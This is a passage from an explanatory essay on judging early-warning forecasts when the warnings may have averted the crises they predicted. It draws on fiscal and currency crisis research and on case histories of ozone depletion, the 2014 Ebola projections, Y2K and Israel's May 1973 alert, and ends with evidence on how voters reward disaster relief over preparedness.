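*When Do We Repair the Roof?* (Honda, Tapsoba and Issifou, 2018) is one of the few studies of how governments respond to such dangers. It covers fiscal crises, in which a government has severe trouble funding itself, and examines 325 signals from 119 countries between 2007 and 2015. Each signal pointed to a crisis about two years ahead. About 60% of the countries facing a signal then reduced their underlying budget deficit.

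This figure shows how often action followed danger, which a scorer needs to estimate the number of averted crises, but not how often a warning caused the action. The signals came from a crisis database that researchers assembled later, so the governments never received them. Many governments also had other reasons to cut their deficits in the years after the 2008 financial crisis.

Officials may be slower to act against a boom than against a deficit, because a boom makes voters richer. Stephen Cecchetti, then chief economic adviser to the Bank for International Settlements, expected regulators' warnings to be largely ignored. He explained in GlobalCapital's *Early warnings will focus politicians' minds, officials hope* that acting on them would mean stopping people from getting rich and buying homes.

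Bussière gives further reasons for delay. Borrowing reserves, raising interest rates and reforming banks are expensive or unpopular right away, while the damage from a crisis is not visible until it happens. A government without a clear majority may be unable to pass reforms, and one facing an election may postpone them. When Bussière and the IMF economist Christian Mulder added elections and political stability to a model of currency crises, these variables had a significant effect.

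Officials who see a danger sometimes avoid the remedy because they fear its effects. In March 1994 an assassin killed Luis Donaldo Colosio, a candidate for president of Mexico, and foreign investors became nervous. Higher interest rates might have persuaded them to keep their money in the country. But Mexico's banks already had many bad loans, and according to *Assessing Financial Vulnerability*, the authorities were probably afraid that higher rates would push the banks into crisis. They held back, the country's reserves fell quickly, and the banking problem became a currency and debt crisis as well.

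### Acting too late

Honda and colleagues also tested whether cutting the deficit prevented fiscal crises. Cuts made before any signal reduced the chance of a crisis by up to about 60%. The estimated reduction from cuts made after a signal was only about 30% and was not statistically significant, so the true effect could have been zero. By these estimates, early cuts would lower a 20% risk to as little as about 8%, and cuts after a signal would lower it to about 14%.

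Timing may not explain the whole difference. Governments that act after a signal may be the ones that know their finances are in the worst state, which would make their cuts look less effective than they were. Honda and colleagues reduced this problem by using earlier values of their variables, but it remains if a government knows about trouble that no indicator yet shows. They were also puzzled that larger cuts after a signal did not necessarily work better than smaller ones. This could be because the countries in the deepest trouble made the largest cuts.

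Another difficulty is that their definition of a crisis includes large-scale borrowing from the IMF. If a government responded to danger by cutting its deficit and arranging a large IMF loan, it would count as having had a crisis even if it never missed a payment to its creditors, and the signal would count as a hit. Edison's index of currency crises had a similar effect, because it could count a defeated attack on a currency as a crisis.

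If governments avert crises mainly by acting early, most averted crises will never be counted as false alarms. When a finance ministry cuts its deficit early enough, the indicator never crosses its threshold, and the scorer counts the absence of a warning as correct. An averted crisis counts as a false alarm only when the government acts later, after the indicator has crossed its threshold, and these later responses seem to work less well.

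### Raising interest rates in a boom

A central bank that receives a warning about a credit boom can raise interest rates to slow it, which is called leaning against the wind. In *Leaning against the Wind and Crisis Risk*, Schularick, ter Steege and Ward (2021) tested this policy using almost all the financial cycles in advanced economies since the nineteenth century. They allowed the effect of a rate rise to depend on whether the economy was in a boom. They found that when central banks chose to lean against booms in credit and asset prices, they were more likely to trigger a crisis than to prevent one.

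This finding is the most direct evidence against the assumption that heeding a warning makes a crisis less likely. Higher rates make it harder for people to repay their loans and lower the price of the houses or shares they bought on credit. If banks are already fragile, the resulting losses could start the crisis that the central bank wanted to avoid.

Central banks are most likely to raise rates when a boom looks most dangerous, and any study of this question has to account for that. Crises could follow rate rises even if the rises helped, just as deaths are common among people who have recently seen a doctor.

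Jiménez and colleagues (2026), in *Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Crises*, propose that economists disagree about rate rises because crisis risk depends on the whole path of interest rates, not only on recent changes. They cite theoretical work in which a long period of low rates encourages borrowing and raises asset prices, and a later rise triggers a crisis.

The historical pattern fits that account. SUERF's policy brief *Loose monetary policy and financial instability* found that central banks' policy, measured in terms of interest rates, was on average 3.5 percentage points looser five years before a crisis than when the crisis began. Crises therefore typically came after rates had been low and then risen.

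Suppose one country's central bank keeps its rate at 1% for five years and then raises it to 4%, while another country's keeps its rate at 3% and then raises it to 6%. Both raised rates by three points. If only the first country has a crisis, the years of cheap borrowing are a better explanation than the increase. A study of recent rate changes alone would miss this difference.

But these replies suggest that the first central bank should have kept rates higher years earlier, before there was much of a boom to warn about. They do not show that it could have avoided a crisis by raising rates after the warning. Honda and colleagues found something similar for budget deficits.

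Schularick and colleagues studied discretionary rate rises, so their finding may not apply to rises under a rule that borrowers knew about and took into account before they borrowed. The finding also doesn't cover other responses, such as higher capital requirements or deposit guarantees, which do not raise the cost of existing loans in the same way.

A harmful response to a warning would distort the forecaster's record in the opposite direction from an averted crisis. Suppose that 30 of 100 warned countries would have a crisis if nobody acted, but central banks in the warned countries raise rates and cause crises in ten more. The scorer then counts 40 hits and 60 false alarms instead of 30 and 70. The forecaster's record improves because the response did damage, as with the cancer model that van Amsterdam and colleagues described.

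### How many false alarms could be averted crises?

The share of averted crises depends on how often officials act and how well their actions work. Let r be the untreated risk after an alarm, s the share of alarms that officials act on, and e the proportion by which acting reduces the risk. If officials are equally likely to act on severe and mild alarms, the observed share of alarms followed by a crisis is

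observed share = r(1 − se),

and the number of averted crises per alarm is r × s × e. An analyst who knows the observed share can therefore work out the averted crises for any assumed values of s and e.

The table does this for the 37% that Berg and Pattillo observed, which leaves 63 of every 100 alarms false. The second and third rows use the response rate and the two effects that Honda and colleagues estimated. Those estimates come from fiscal crises, so they are only a rough guide to currency crises.

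| Alarms acted on | Effect of acting on the risk | Untreated risk | Averted crises per 100 alarms | Share of the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% lower | 39% | 2 | 4% |
| 60% | 30% lower | 45% | 8 | 13% |
| 60% | 60% lower | 58% | 21 | 33% |
| 90% | 60% lower | 80% | 43 | 69% |
| 60% | 30% higher | 31% | None (6 extra crises) | 0% |

The second row is probably the most relevant, because its effect comes from governments that acted after a signal. It implies that about one false alarm in eight was an averted crisis. The third row favors the forecaster by assuming that late action works as well as early action, but it still leaves two thirds of the false alarms unexplained.

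A forecaster would need much stronger assumptions to excuse more than half of the false alarms. Even if each response cut the risk by 60%, officials would have to act on more than three quarters of the alarms. Cecchetti's and Bussière's accounts of how politicians behave make that hard to believe.

The estimates would rise if officials concentrated on the most dangerous cases, as in the example of 100 severe and mild alarms. They would fall to zero if the 30% effect, which was not statistically significant, were due to chance. So the table leaves open the possibility that no false alarms were averted crises, but it rules out the claim that nearly all of them were, unless someone can show that governments responded both often and well.

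The economist Yaroslava Babych proposed a more direct approach in *The art of averting financial crises*. She planned to match each false alarm with a correct alarm that had similar signals, then compare the timing of the warnings, the outside shocks and any policy response. She expected the warnings before averted crises to be earlier, stronger and easier to manage. That pattern would help identify which false alarms deserve a closer look, but a scorer would still need a record of the policy response to tell an averted crisis from good luck.

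Future records may contain more averted crises. *Early Warning Systems for Banking Crises* (Davis and Karim, 2020) notes that since 2007 discussions of financial stability have closely linked warning systems with macroprudential surveillance, the monitoring of threats to the financial system as a whole. If supervisors now act on indicators more often than they did before 1997, a new false alarm is more likely than an old one to be an averted crisis.

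### A published model meets the 2008 crisis

In 1999 Bussière and Mulder published a simple model of which countries were most exposed to a currency crisis, and this time governments had the chance to respond. The model has three inputs: a country's short-term foreign debt relative to its reserves, its current account deficit (roughly how much more it pays to the rest of the world than it receives), and how far its currency had risen over the previous four years.

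The debt measure had attracted attention after the Asian crisis. Goldstein and colleagues listed short-term debt for ten Asian and Latin American countries in mid-1997. It exceeded reserves in five of them, ranging from 107% in Thailand to 300% in South Korea. All five suffered financial turmoil in those years. Speculators attacked Argentina's currency too, but the attack failed.

The IMF drew on Bussière and Mulder's results when it advised countries in 2000 and 2001 on how much to hold in reserve. Many countries then built up their reserves, which Bussière takes as suggestive evidence that policymakers had learned from models like this one. Malaysia's short-term debt, for example, fell from 55% of its reserves in mid-1997 to about 25% before the 2008 crisis.

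According to Bussière, if governments were heeding the warnings, there should be fewer crises, the model should fail to explain those that still happened, and the indicators should improve. If the warnings were self-fulfilling, the model should predict much better than before.

Bussière tested the model by applying its equation, unchanged, to 19 countries in the last months of 2008, after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The outcome was pressure on each currency, measured by combining its fall in value with the country's loss of reserves. The correlation between predicted and actual pressure was about 0.6. The five countries the model ranked as most exposed (Turkey, Hungary, Brazil, Poland and Chile) were all among the nine that came under the most pressure.

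The model explained about 34% of the differences between countries, compared with about 48% in the data Bussière and Mulder used to build it. Successful policy might account for some of the decline, but most models do worse on new data. The model was far off on Russia, which ranked sixteenth for predicted pressure and second for actual pressure. It still had predictive value after nine years of publicity, which it would have lost if governments had fully offset the dangers it measured.

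Other evidence from 2008 is less favourable. Bussière reports that Rose and Spiegel studied 107 countries and could not link most of the commonly cited causes of the crisis to the countries that suffered. They measured the crisis by combining economic output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates. Bussière thought this mixed events with different causes, and that warnings work better for one narrowly defined kind of crisis.

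The build-up of reserves also shows why a heeded warning may not produce a false alarm. When a country acquires more reserves, its indicators improve and the model's warning soon ends. If the country instead arranges an emergency credit line, it is safer, but its debt and reserves look as bad as before, so the warning continues. A scorer looking for averted crises should therefore focus mainly on responses that reduce the danger without changing the indicators.

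Hungary and Turkey were the two clearest false alarms in Bussière's test, because the model predicted more pressure than they experienced. Hungary's short-term debt was slightly larger than its reserves, and Turkey had a current account deficit of 8.2% of national income. But the danger was real, since Hungary had the eighth highest pressure of the 19 countries and Turkey the sixth. If the test had scored only whether each country came under serious pressure, both alarms might have counted as hits.

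Some monitored indicators do perform badly. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study by Rojas-Suarez of banks in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. The ratio of a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets, a standard measure of bank safety, signaled only 7% of cases of bank trouble. Its noise-to-signal ratio was 2.86, much worse than chance. The gap between the interest rates banks charged on loans and paid on deposits signaled 73% of cases, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.28.

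Supervisors could have produced some of the false alarms by stepping in whenever a bank's capital was low. But this would not explain why so many other banks got into trouble while reporting adequate capital. Hidden losses explain this better, and they would be a reason to distrust the capital measure rather than to credit the supervisors.

### When a public warning may start the crisis

Warnings can also get more credit than they deserve by causing the crises they predict. Berg and Pattillo noted in their 1999 paper that if investors concentrate on one variable, a bad reading could set off a crisis that would not otherwise have happened. Such an effect cannot explain the 31 hits in their test, since nobody published those alarms at the time. It is a more serious possibility for credit ratings, which investors see immediately.

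*Assessing Financial Vulnerability* summarises a report in which the rating agency Moody's defended its record after the Asian crisis. Moody's argued, among other things, that its rating changes had widened the gap between the interest rates paid by the crisis countries and those paid by safer borrowers. This suggests that investors paid attention to the ratings. But a country that has to pay more to borrow is more likely to run into trouble, so the same evidence would also fit a downgrade that made the crisis worse.

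In Asia, most downgrades came too late to have started the crisis. Moody's rated Thailand's foreign-currency debt A2 in both January 1996 and late June 1997, just before the country devalued its currency. By December, it had cut the rating to Baa1. Standard & Poor's also kept its rating for this debt unchanged until after the devaluation.

To tell an accurate warning from a self-fulfilling one, a scorer would have to ask whether the country could have kept repaying its debts if investors had not heard the warning. A government that could not repay at any plausible interest rate was heading for a crisis anyway. If it could have repaid at 6% but not at the 12% that investors demanded after a downgrade, the warning may have caused the crisis. It would help to compare countries that received a public warning with countries that had similar debts but received none, as long as the rating agency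 had not singled out the weaker ones.

Fear of causing a crisis may keep some warnings from being published. *Assessing Financial Vulnerability* mentions the argument that rating agencies and the IMF hesitate to publish warnings about countries they think are vulnerable, in case they are accused of bringing on the crisis. By 1996 IMF staff were increasingly worried about Thailand's growing current account deficit, failing banks and signs of an asset price bubble. But an external evaluation of the IMF's work found that the tone of its published reports before December 1997 was "excessively bland". The evaluation also found that, apart from Thailand, the IMF had largely failed to spot the countries that were in danger, so the lack of public warnings was only partly due to the IMF keeping its concerns private.

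Bussière suggests strict confidentiality as an obvious way to prevent warnings from causing the crises they predict. Confidentiality would also change the public record. Suppose the IMF privately warns ten governments, all of which would have a crisis if they did nothing. Six respond and avert it, and four do not. Had the IMF published its warnings, an outside scorer would count four hits and six false alarms. With private warnings, the scorer counts four missed crises and six countries that correctly received no warning, and concludes that the IMF predicted none of the crises.

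A government may not welcome the conclusion that it is vulnerable, even when the warning is private. Bussière thinks that a published method makes such conclusions harder to suppress. A visible response to a warning can also cause alarm. Bussière quotes Shin Hyun-song, an economic adviser to the South Korean government, who said in 2010 that being seen going to the IMF is a very strong sign that an economy is in serious trouble. A government that shares this view may refuse a loan that would protect it.

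One way to reduce the risk of panic is to describe dangers and remedies instead of predicting a crisis in a particular country. *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (IMF, 2010) describes the IMF's Early Warning Exercise, which draws on the expertise of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The exercise covers "tail risks", unlikely but very damaging events outside the IMF's main forecast. For each risk, it aims to show how officials could recognise it emerging and which policies they would then need to change.

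This is close to a conditional warning, and it gives officials more to act on than a bare probability. But the usual scorecard is almost useless for judging it. If the IMF names ten independent tail risks, each with a 5% chance of happening, there is about a 60% chance that none of them happens even if nobody responds. Ten apparent false alarms would then be the most likely result even if the IMF's probabilities were exactly right, and would not be evidence that it had averted anything.

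## Case histories of disasters that did not happen

Nobody can model an economy well enough to say with much confidence which crises a government averted, but the evidence is sometimes better for other kinds of danger. In four well-known cases, people took costly action against a predicted disaster, and the disaster did not happen. The predicted disasters were the destruction of the ozone layer, a vast Ebola epidemic in 2014, the failure of the world's computers in 2000, and an Egyptian attack on Israel in May 1973. The action almost certainly prevented great harm in the ozone case, but in the Israeli case there may have been no attack to prevent. People remember these cases for how they ended, so the cases don't show how often warnings work.

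### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. CFCs break down there and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up. With less ozone, more of the sun's ultraviolet light reaches the ground.

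The warning led to a ban on CFCs in spray cans by the late 1970s, but by 1980 production was rising again because industry was using more of them for refrigeration and foam. In 1985 an international scientific assessment concluded that the gases were a serious threat. Two years later governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which limited production, and later amendments ended most of it.

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which nobody had noticed the danger and production of ozone-depleting chemicals had grown by 3% a year from 1974. That world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the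 northern mid-latitudes.

The broad result is believable because the model reproduced past ozone levels well when it was run with the actual history of CFCs and sea temperatures, though its values were slightly too high. The simulated world differed mainly in the amount of CFCs and similar gases. Newman and colleagues also ran the scenario through a simpler model with different chemistry and physics, and the results agreed closely.

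The later decades are less certain, since nobody has observed an atmosphere with that much chlorine. CFCs also trap heat, and the extra amount would have warmed the surface by very roughly 0.25°C by 2010, but the simulated oceans did not respond to this warming. The model also left out the effect of the extra ultraviolet light on the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. Neither omission seems likely to change the main result.

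The amount of CFCs that industry would have produced is more uncertain. The assumed growth of 3% a year was cautious, since production had been growing by 12–17% a year before 1974. At 3%, annual production would have been about four times the 1974 level by 2020, and at 7% about 22 times. An earlier study by Prather and colleagues assumed growth of roughly 5–7% and found that the world would have lost 10% of its ozone by 1999. In that study, chlorine in the stratosphere reached 9 parts per billion in about 2002. In the later simulation, chlorine in the upper stratosphere reached that level in about 2019. An error in the assumed growth rate therefore mostly changes when the damage would have occurred.

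It is harder to believe that everyone would have kept making CFCs until 2065 while the ozone layer disappeared. Without the 1974 warning, scientists would probably have discovered the problem later, when the damage was easier to see, and governments would have acted then. The 67% figure therefore overstates how much loss the warning averted, because it assumes no response at all. The 17% loss by 2020 is a more plausible guide to the effect of a few decades' delay, though it also assumes that nobody acted in the meantime.

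Chlorine and bromine from these gases are now declining, as expected from the chemistry when production stops. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades. Newman once projected a return to 1980 levels by 2032, according to Live Science's *Climate Success Story*. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected later dates, around 2040 for most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

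### Ebola in West Africa

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by 20 January 2015. The World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 5,864 cases in West Africa so far that year (Sheridan, *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, 2014). The WHO's final count for the two countries was about 25,000 reported cases over the entire epidemic.

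In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) projected 550,000 reported cases, then multiplied by 2.5 to include unreported ones, which gave 1.4 million. They derived the multiplier by comparing their model's estimate of hospital beds in use with experts' estimate. The 550,000 is therefore the figure to compare with reported cases, and it was still 22 times the eventual total.

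The warning was also conditional, because the projection assumed no additional measures against the disease and no change in people's behaviour, such as safer burials. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) stated that condition before giving the number. Meltzer and colleagues also projected that if, by late December, about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they were less likely to infect anyone, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. They noted that governments had already promised help, and that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as that help arrived.

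CDC's director, Tom Frieden, used the projection to ask for that help, telling reporters that a surge in effort could "break the back of the epidemic", according to Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic*. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that by January, when CDC replaced the projection, the response had included new treatment units, home care kits and community education. Scoring the September figure as a failed forecast would be unfair, because its condition did not hold.

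The no-action figure could still have been wrong. Meltzer and colleagues checked their model against reports from about two weeks after their data ended. Its estimate was 9% too high for Liberia (2,618 cases against 2,407) and 7% too low for Sierra Leone (1,505 against 1,620). The fit was good, but the projection ran for almost five months, and small errors in the growth rate compound. The table starts from the 8,000 cases the model predicted for 30 September and shows how many there would be 112 days later if cases kept doubling at a constant rate.

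| Doubling time | Cases by 20 January |
|---|---|
| 18 days | 600,000 |
| 20 days | 390,000 |
| 25 days | 180,000 |
| 30 days | 110,000 |
| 40 days | 56,000 |

The 550,000 projection implies a doubling time of about 18 days. Cases in Liberia were doubling every 15–20 days and those in Sierra Leone every 30–40 days. If growth had slowed to a doubling every 25 days, there would have been less than a third as many cases in January. Yet after two weeks the counts would have differed by only about 14%, not much more than the errors in the test. So the test could show that the model was roughly right about September, but it could not confirm the January projection.

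Meltzer and colleagues listed this as their first limitation and suggested that projecting no more than about three months ahead might be better. Extrapolating for longer gave 1.4 million cases in two countries with 10.4 million people, or more than one person in eight. People who saw their neighbours dying would probably have changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead long before cases reached that number, with or without a warning from CDC.

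The model also seems to have been too pessimistic about what a response could achieve. In one scenario, treatment units began to expand on 23 September and held 70% of patients by 22 December, but new cases still peaked at 1,335 a day. At that rate, the two countries would have passed their actual total for the whole epidemic in 19 days. *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola*, also from 2014, forecast no peak before the end of the year and suggested that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to stop the epidemic. Either the real response was faster and broader than the modellers assumed, or the epidemic would have slowed more than they expected anyway.

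Meltzer and colleagues' best-known argument for urgency is their finding that each 30-day delay would roughly triple the peak number of daily cases. But anything that doubles every 18 days roughly triples in 30, so the finding restates the same growth assumption and does not settle the question.

There is good evidence that the response helped, but poor evidence of how much. A patient in isolation infects fewer people, so more isolation must have prevented some cases. But crediting the response with the full difference between 550,000 and 25,000 would treat an extrapolation as an observation.

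### The year 2000 computer problem

Early programmers often stored years as two digits to save memory, so in January 2000 a computer might read "00" as 1900. By the late 1990s many people expected this to cause widespread failures and severe economic damage, and a few expected the end of civilisation. Companies and governments rewrote millions of lines of code and replaced equipment they thought might fail. This work may have cost as much as US$500 billion worldwide.

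Very little went wrong at the start of 2000. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) reports that in Australia and New Zealand, which reached the new year first, the most serious early failure was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. There were some larger faults elsewhere, including a US spy satellite that stopped working for a few days, according to *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* in The Irish Times.

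Quiggin, an Australian economist, had publicly doubted the danger of the "millennium bug" in 1999. His main evidence was that places that had done little to prepare also had little trouble. Italy's official committee on the problem first met in February 1999, and with months to go its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely, as did many small businesses and schools in countries that were spending heavily.

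In November 1999 a British body called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year because their preparations seemed inadequate. This amounted to a forecast of what would happen without enough repairs. It could be tested directly in those countries, and it was wrong.

John Koskinen, who coordinated the American programme, maintained that without the work of the previous two years "the world as we knew it would end". In answer to sceptics, the council he led suggested that some countries had escaped because they depended less on computers. A related argument was that these countries had been able to use information and tools from the United States. The council also said that small firms tended not to report faults they could fix quickly. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of companies said they had already had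 faults related to the date change, though the public had heard about almost none of them.

Quiggin found the first of these answers absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He also pointed out that countries with older equipment should have had more trouble, because the problem was supposed to be worst in old code. He asked why Australia had not relied on American information if other countries could get by on it.

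The argument that Italy benefited from repairs made elsewhere deserves more weight than Quiggin gave it. A software company that corrected an accounting program for its American customers could send the corrected version to Italy too, and Italian firms would then have benefited from the American work. But this applies only to shared software. It cannot explain why Italy did not need the country-by-country checking of lifts, factory controls and other equipment that Australia and the United States had insisted on.

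The surveys support both sides. If over 70% of companies found faults, the bug was real and common. But if hardly anyone outside those companies noticed, most faults were cheap to fix when they appeared. Quiggin called fixing faults as they appear "fix on failure" and thought it would have suited most systems. He favoured a vigorous repair effort for the few that had to run without interruption, such as an aircraft's navigation system. Italy also repaired critical systems, though many advocates of repairs thought it did so inadequately. The comparison between countries is therefore good evidence against the most expensive, comprehensive programmes, but we can infer little from it about what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

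Quiggin also argued that people should have recognised the exaggeration by mid-1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, which should have exposed some of the faulty code. The Gartner Group, a consulting firm, had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero critical failures, even without further repairs.

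This is a reasonable argument against the last few months of spending. It is weaker against the earlier work, because the quiet months of 1999 came after organisations had made many repairs. Financial programs also process dates in a new financial year before other systems do, so their success is not a reliable guide to whether a power station's controls will work.

Better evidence would have been fairly easy to collect. An engineer can copy an unrepaired program onto a spare computer, set the clock to 31 December 1999 and watch what happens. If companies had done this with a random sample of their systems and published the results, they could have estimated how many would fail and how long each would take to fix. Isolated tests would have missed failures that spread between organisations, but they would have been a good way to decide which systems to repair first.

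Few people had a reason to check whether the Y2K repairs had been necessary. Quiggin notes that a manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money and might face a lawsuit if anything broke. One who recommended repairs could credit them if the new year passed quietly. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but its official report on the programme was 17 pages long and did not try to compare costs and benefits.

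In 2005 Quiggin thought most people had come to accept the sceptics' view of Y2K, but 25 years after the event he was less sure. In *Y2K*, he observed that hardly anyone had changed their mind, that the people who did the repairs still considered them a great success, and that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on who was right.

### Israel's alert in May 1973

Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and by early 1973 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, was openly threatening to fight for it. That spring Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Egypt planned to attack in May. Israeli military intelligence thought war unlikely, but the army prepared for it anyway, at considerable expense, and no attack came. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, before Israel had mobilised most of its reserves.

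Many Israelis came to believe that the May alert had deterred Egypt. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes this, using minutes of Israeli government and military meetings and the memoirs of Egyptians involved in planning the war. According to the article, Israeli leaders did not think in May that war was imminent, and most of their measures were for the medium and long term. Even the call-up of reservists was for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

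Zamir remembered the call-up differently. Opall-Rome's *40 Years Later* (2013) describes a conference at which he said his warning had prompted it. He also called the warning a mistake, explaining that he had known Egypt intended to attack, but not when. A call-up like the one he remembered would have been a visible response that could have deterred Egypt, but there was hardly any response if the minutes are more accurate.

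The deterrence explanation also requires that Egypt was about to attack, and Egyptian accounts offer little support for this. Okasha (2023), in *Fifty years on*, writes that Sadat did not intend to start the war in May, and that Egypt moved troops towards the Suez Canal to see how quickly Israel would react and to get the Israelis used to false alarms. Okasha directs a research centre in Cairo and was writing for the war's fiftieth anniversary, when it would have been tempting to present every Israeli mistake as part of an Egyptian plan. Another Egyptian account, Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War*, describes a deception plan meant to suggest that Egypt did not intend to fight at all, which repeated threats of war would seem to undermine.

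Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, gave a rival explanation for the quiet summer, claiming credit for getting the Soviet Union to persuade Sadat to wait until after a US–Soviet summit in June. But *We Will be Two Ismails*, a chapter on Egyptian and Soviet planning, argues that the October timing had already been settled. If so, neither Kissinger nor the Israeli army averted a war in May.

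American officials were sceptical at the time. The CIA's *Assessment of Indications of Hostilities Between the Arab States and Israel* (1973), dated 5 May, concluded that Arab military moves could be preparation for war but were also a way to put pressure on Israel and the United States. Ten days later, Saunders's memo to Kissinger, *WSAG Meeting on Mid East Tensions* (1973), reported that most Egyptian troop movements had ordinary explanations and that Egypt had not moved large numbers of anti-aircraft missiles towards the canal, which would have been more worrying. Saunders thought the chance that Sadat intended to fight was low.

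The CIA's *Possible Egyptian-Israeli Hostilities* (17 May 1973) was the most careful of these forecasts. It judged major fighting unlikely in the next few weeks but expected the danger to rise if the June summit and a debate at the United Nations gave Sadat nothing useful. It was right about the timing. But it also ruled out wide-ranging ground warfare in 1973 and said that Egypt could not take and hold any part of Sinai against Israeli opposition. In October, Egypt's army crossed the canal in force and held territory on the other side. An analyst can therefore correctly predict that an attack is not imminent partly because of a mistaken belief about the enemy, and the correct prediction then makes that belief look sound.

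Whether Zamir's warning was a false alarm depends on the time allowed. It was false if a scorer allows a month, but a hit under the 24-month window that Kaminsky and colleagues used for currency crises, because the war came about five months later. A long window is too generous to a forecaster who keeps changing the date, since he will eventually be right if there is a war at all. One of the sources behind the spring alarm was Ashraf Marwan, an aide to Sadat who spied for the Mossad. According to a critical article published by ICGS, an Israeli organisation, Marwan gave a succession of dates for the attack between June 1972 and July 1973.

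Israel could not wait to see which date was right, because its defence depended on calling up civilians in time. Zamir said that the May mistake let his critics dismiss later, more precise warnings as disinformation. The mistake probably also made military intelligence harder to challenge, since its analysts had been right in May that war was unlikely, when the army was preparing for it. In October they still thought war unlikely. According to the Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*, a message from Zamir, sent after he met Marwan in London, overturned that estimate by warning that the attack would come on 6 October. By then Israel had only hours to prepare.

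But the surprise also had causes unrelated to the May alert. Egypt disguised its final preparations as an annual exercise. Israeli intelligence also held a theory, known as the "conception", that Egypt would not fight until it could strike deep inside Israel and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* argues that the alarm in the spring came from this theory, because Egypt had just received Libyan and Iraqi aircraft that met the theory's condition for war. The government then ordered the army to be ready for war at the end of the summer. That timing was almost exactly right, but the order had little effect when the time came.

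Eli Zeira, who led military intelligence in 1973, admitted at the same conference as Zamir that he had believed the conception. But he claimed that the defence minister knew war was highly probable, and said it was still a riddle why the government had not called up enough reserves. Zeira and Zamir both had reputations to protect, and had spent decades blaming each other in public and in court. The May alarm may well have slowed Israel's reaction in October, but nobody can say for certain that it did, or by how much.

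### Models, comparison groups and an enemy's files

The evidence is best for ozone because people's choices affected the outcome mainly through how much CFC they produced. The rest depended on chemistry and physics, which work the same way whether or not governments sign a treaty. Scientists could therefore test a model against the real world, where governments acted, and use it to study what would have happened if they had not. With Ebola, people's choices changed how fast the disease itself spread, so a growth rate estimated in August would stay correct only if people kept behaving as they had in August. Lucas raised the same difficulty about economic models.

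Where a model depends on behaviour, comparison groups can help. Suppose a washed-out road had delayed the opening of treatment units in some Liberian districts but not in otherwise similar ones. Comparing later cases in the two groups would have measured the units' effect more directly than a five-month projection, although infected people travelling between districts would have made the difference less clear. The year 2000 problem allowed much larger comparisons, because whole countries and millions of firms had done very little to prepare. Their experience is a good guide to the value of doing more than the minimum, but not to what would have happened without any repairs, since every country could use software that had been corrected elsewhere.

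Neither method is much use for a single decision by one leader. An Egyptian order to attack in May, followed by a cancellation citing Israel's mobilisation, would be more convincing evidence that the May alert deterred Sadat than any simulation. The absence of those documents would prove less, because Sadat could have changed his mind without writing down why, and the Egyptians who later published memoirs knew that the war had begun in October.

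## How people judge warnings and prevention

Historians can spend years deciding whether a response averted a disaster, but voters and officials have to judge sooner and with less information. Their judgments affect which policies get money and whether people listen to the next warning. Researchers have good evidence on how voters reward spending on disasters and some on how people react to narrow escapes, but they have rarely tested whether people blame forecasters whose warnings averted a crisis.

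### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared the results of five US presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, with federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. They allowed for national swings and measured changes within each county, so lasting differences between counties cannot explain their findings.

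When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. For the same increase in preparedness spending, the figures imply an effect between a loss of about 0.6 points and a gain of about 0.1, so any reward was much smaller than the one for relief.

The relief result has a weakness, because counties that had backed the president's party at the previous election received more relief. Healy and Malhotra controlled for past votes, but an administration that sent money to places where its support was already growing could produce the same pattern.

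They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle. Assuming 4% interest and benefits that wear off by 6% a year, they put the total at about $15. The $7.37 figure is quite uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from about $1.60 to $13. The government had also probably funded the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would prevent less. Even so, preparedness seems to have been a bargain, and the government was spending only about $195 million a year on it, compared with $3 billion on relief.

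Healy and Malhotra considered several reasons why voters might not reward it.

| Possible reason | What the election data showed |
|---|---|
| Voters prefer money paid to individuals | Relief paid to individuals won votes, but shared relief such as debris removal did not |
| The benefits come after the politician has left office | Projects finished within one presidential term won no votes either |
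| Voters care only about recent spending | Spending in the last year had about the same effect as spending over three years |
| Voters do not notice small projects | Larger projects won no more votes, but there were no data on news coverage |
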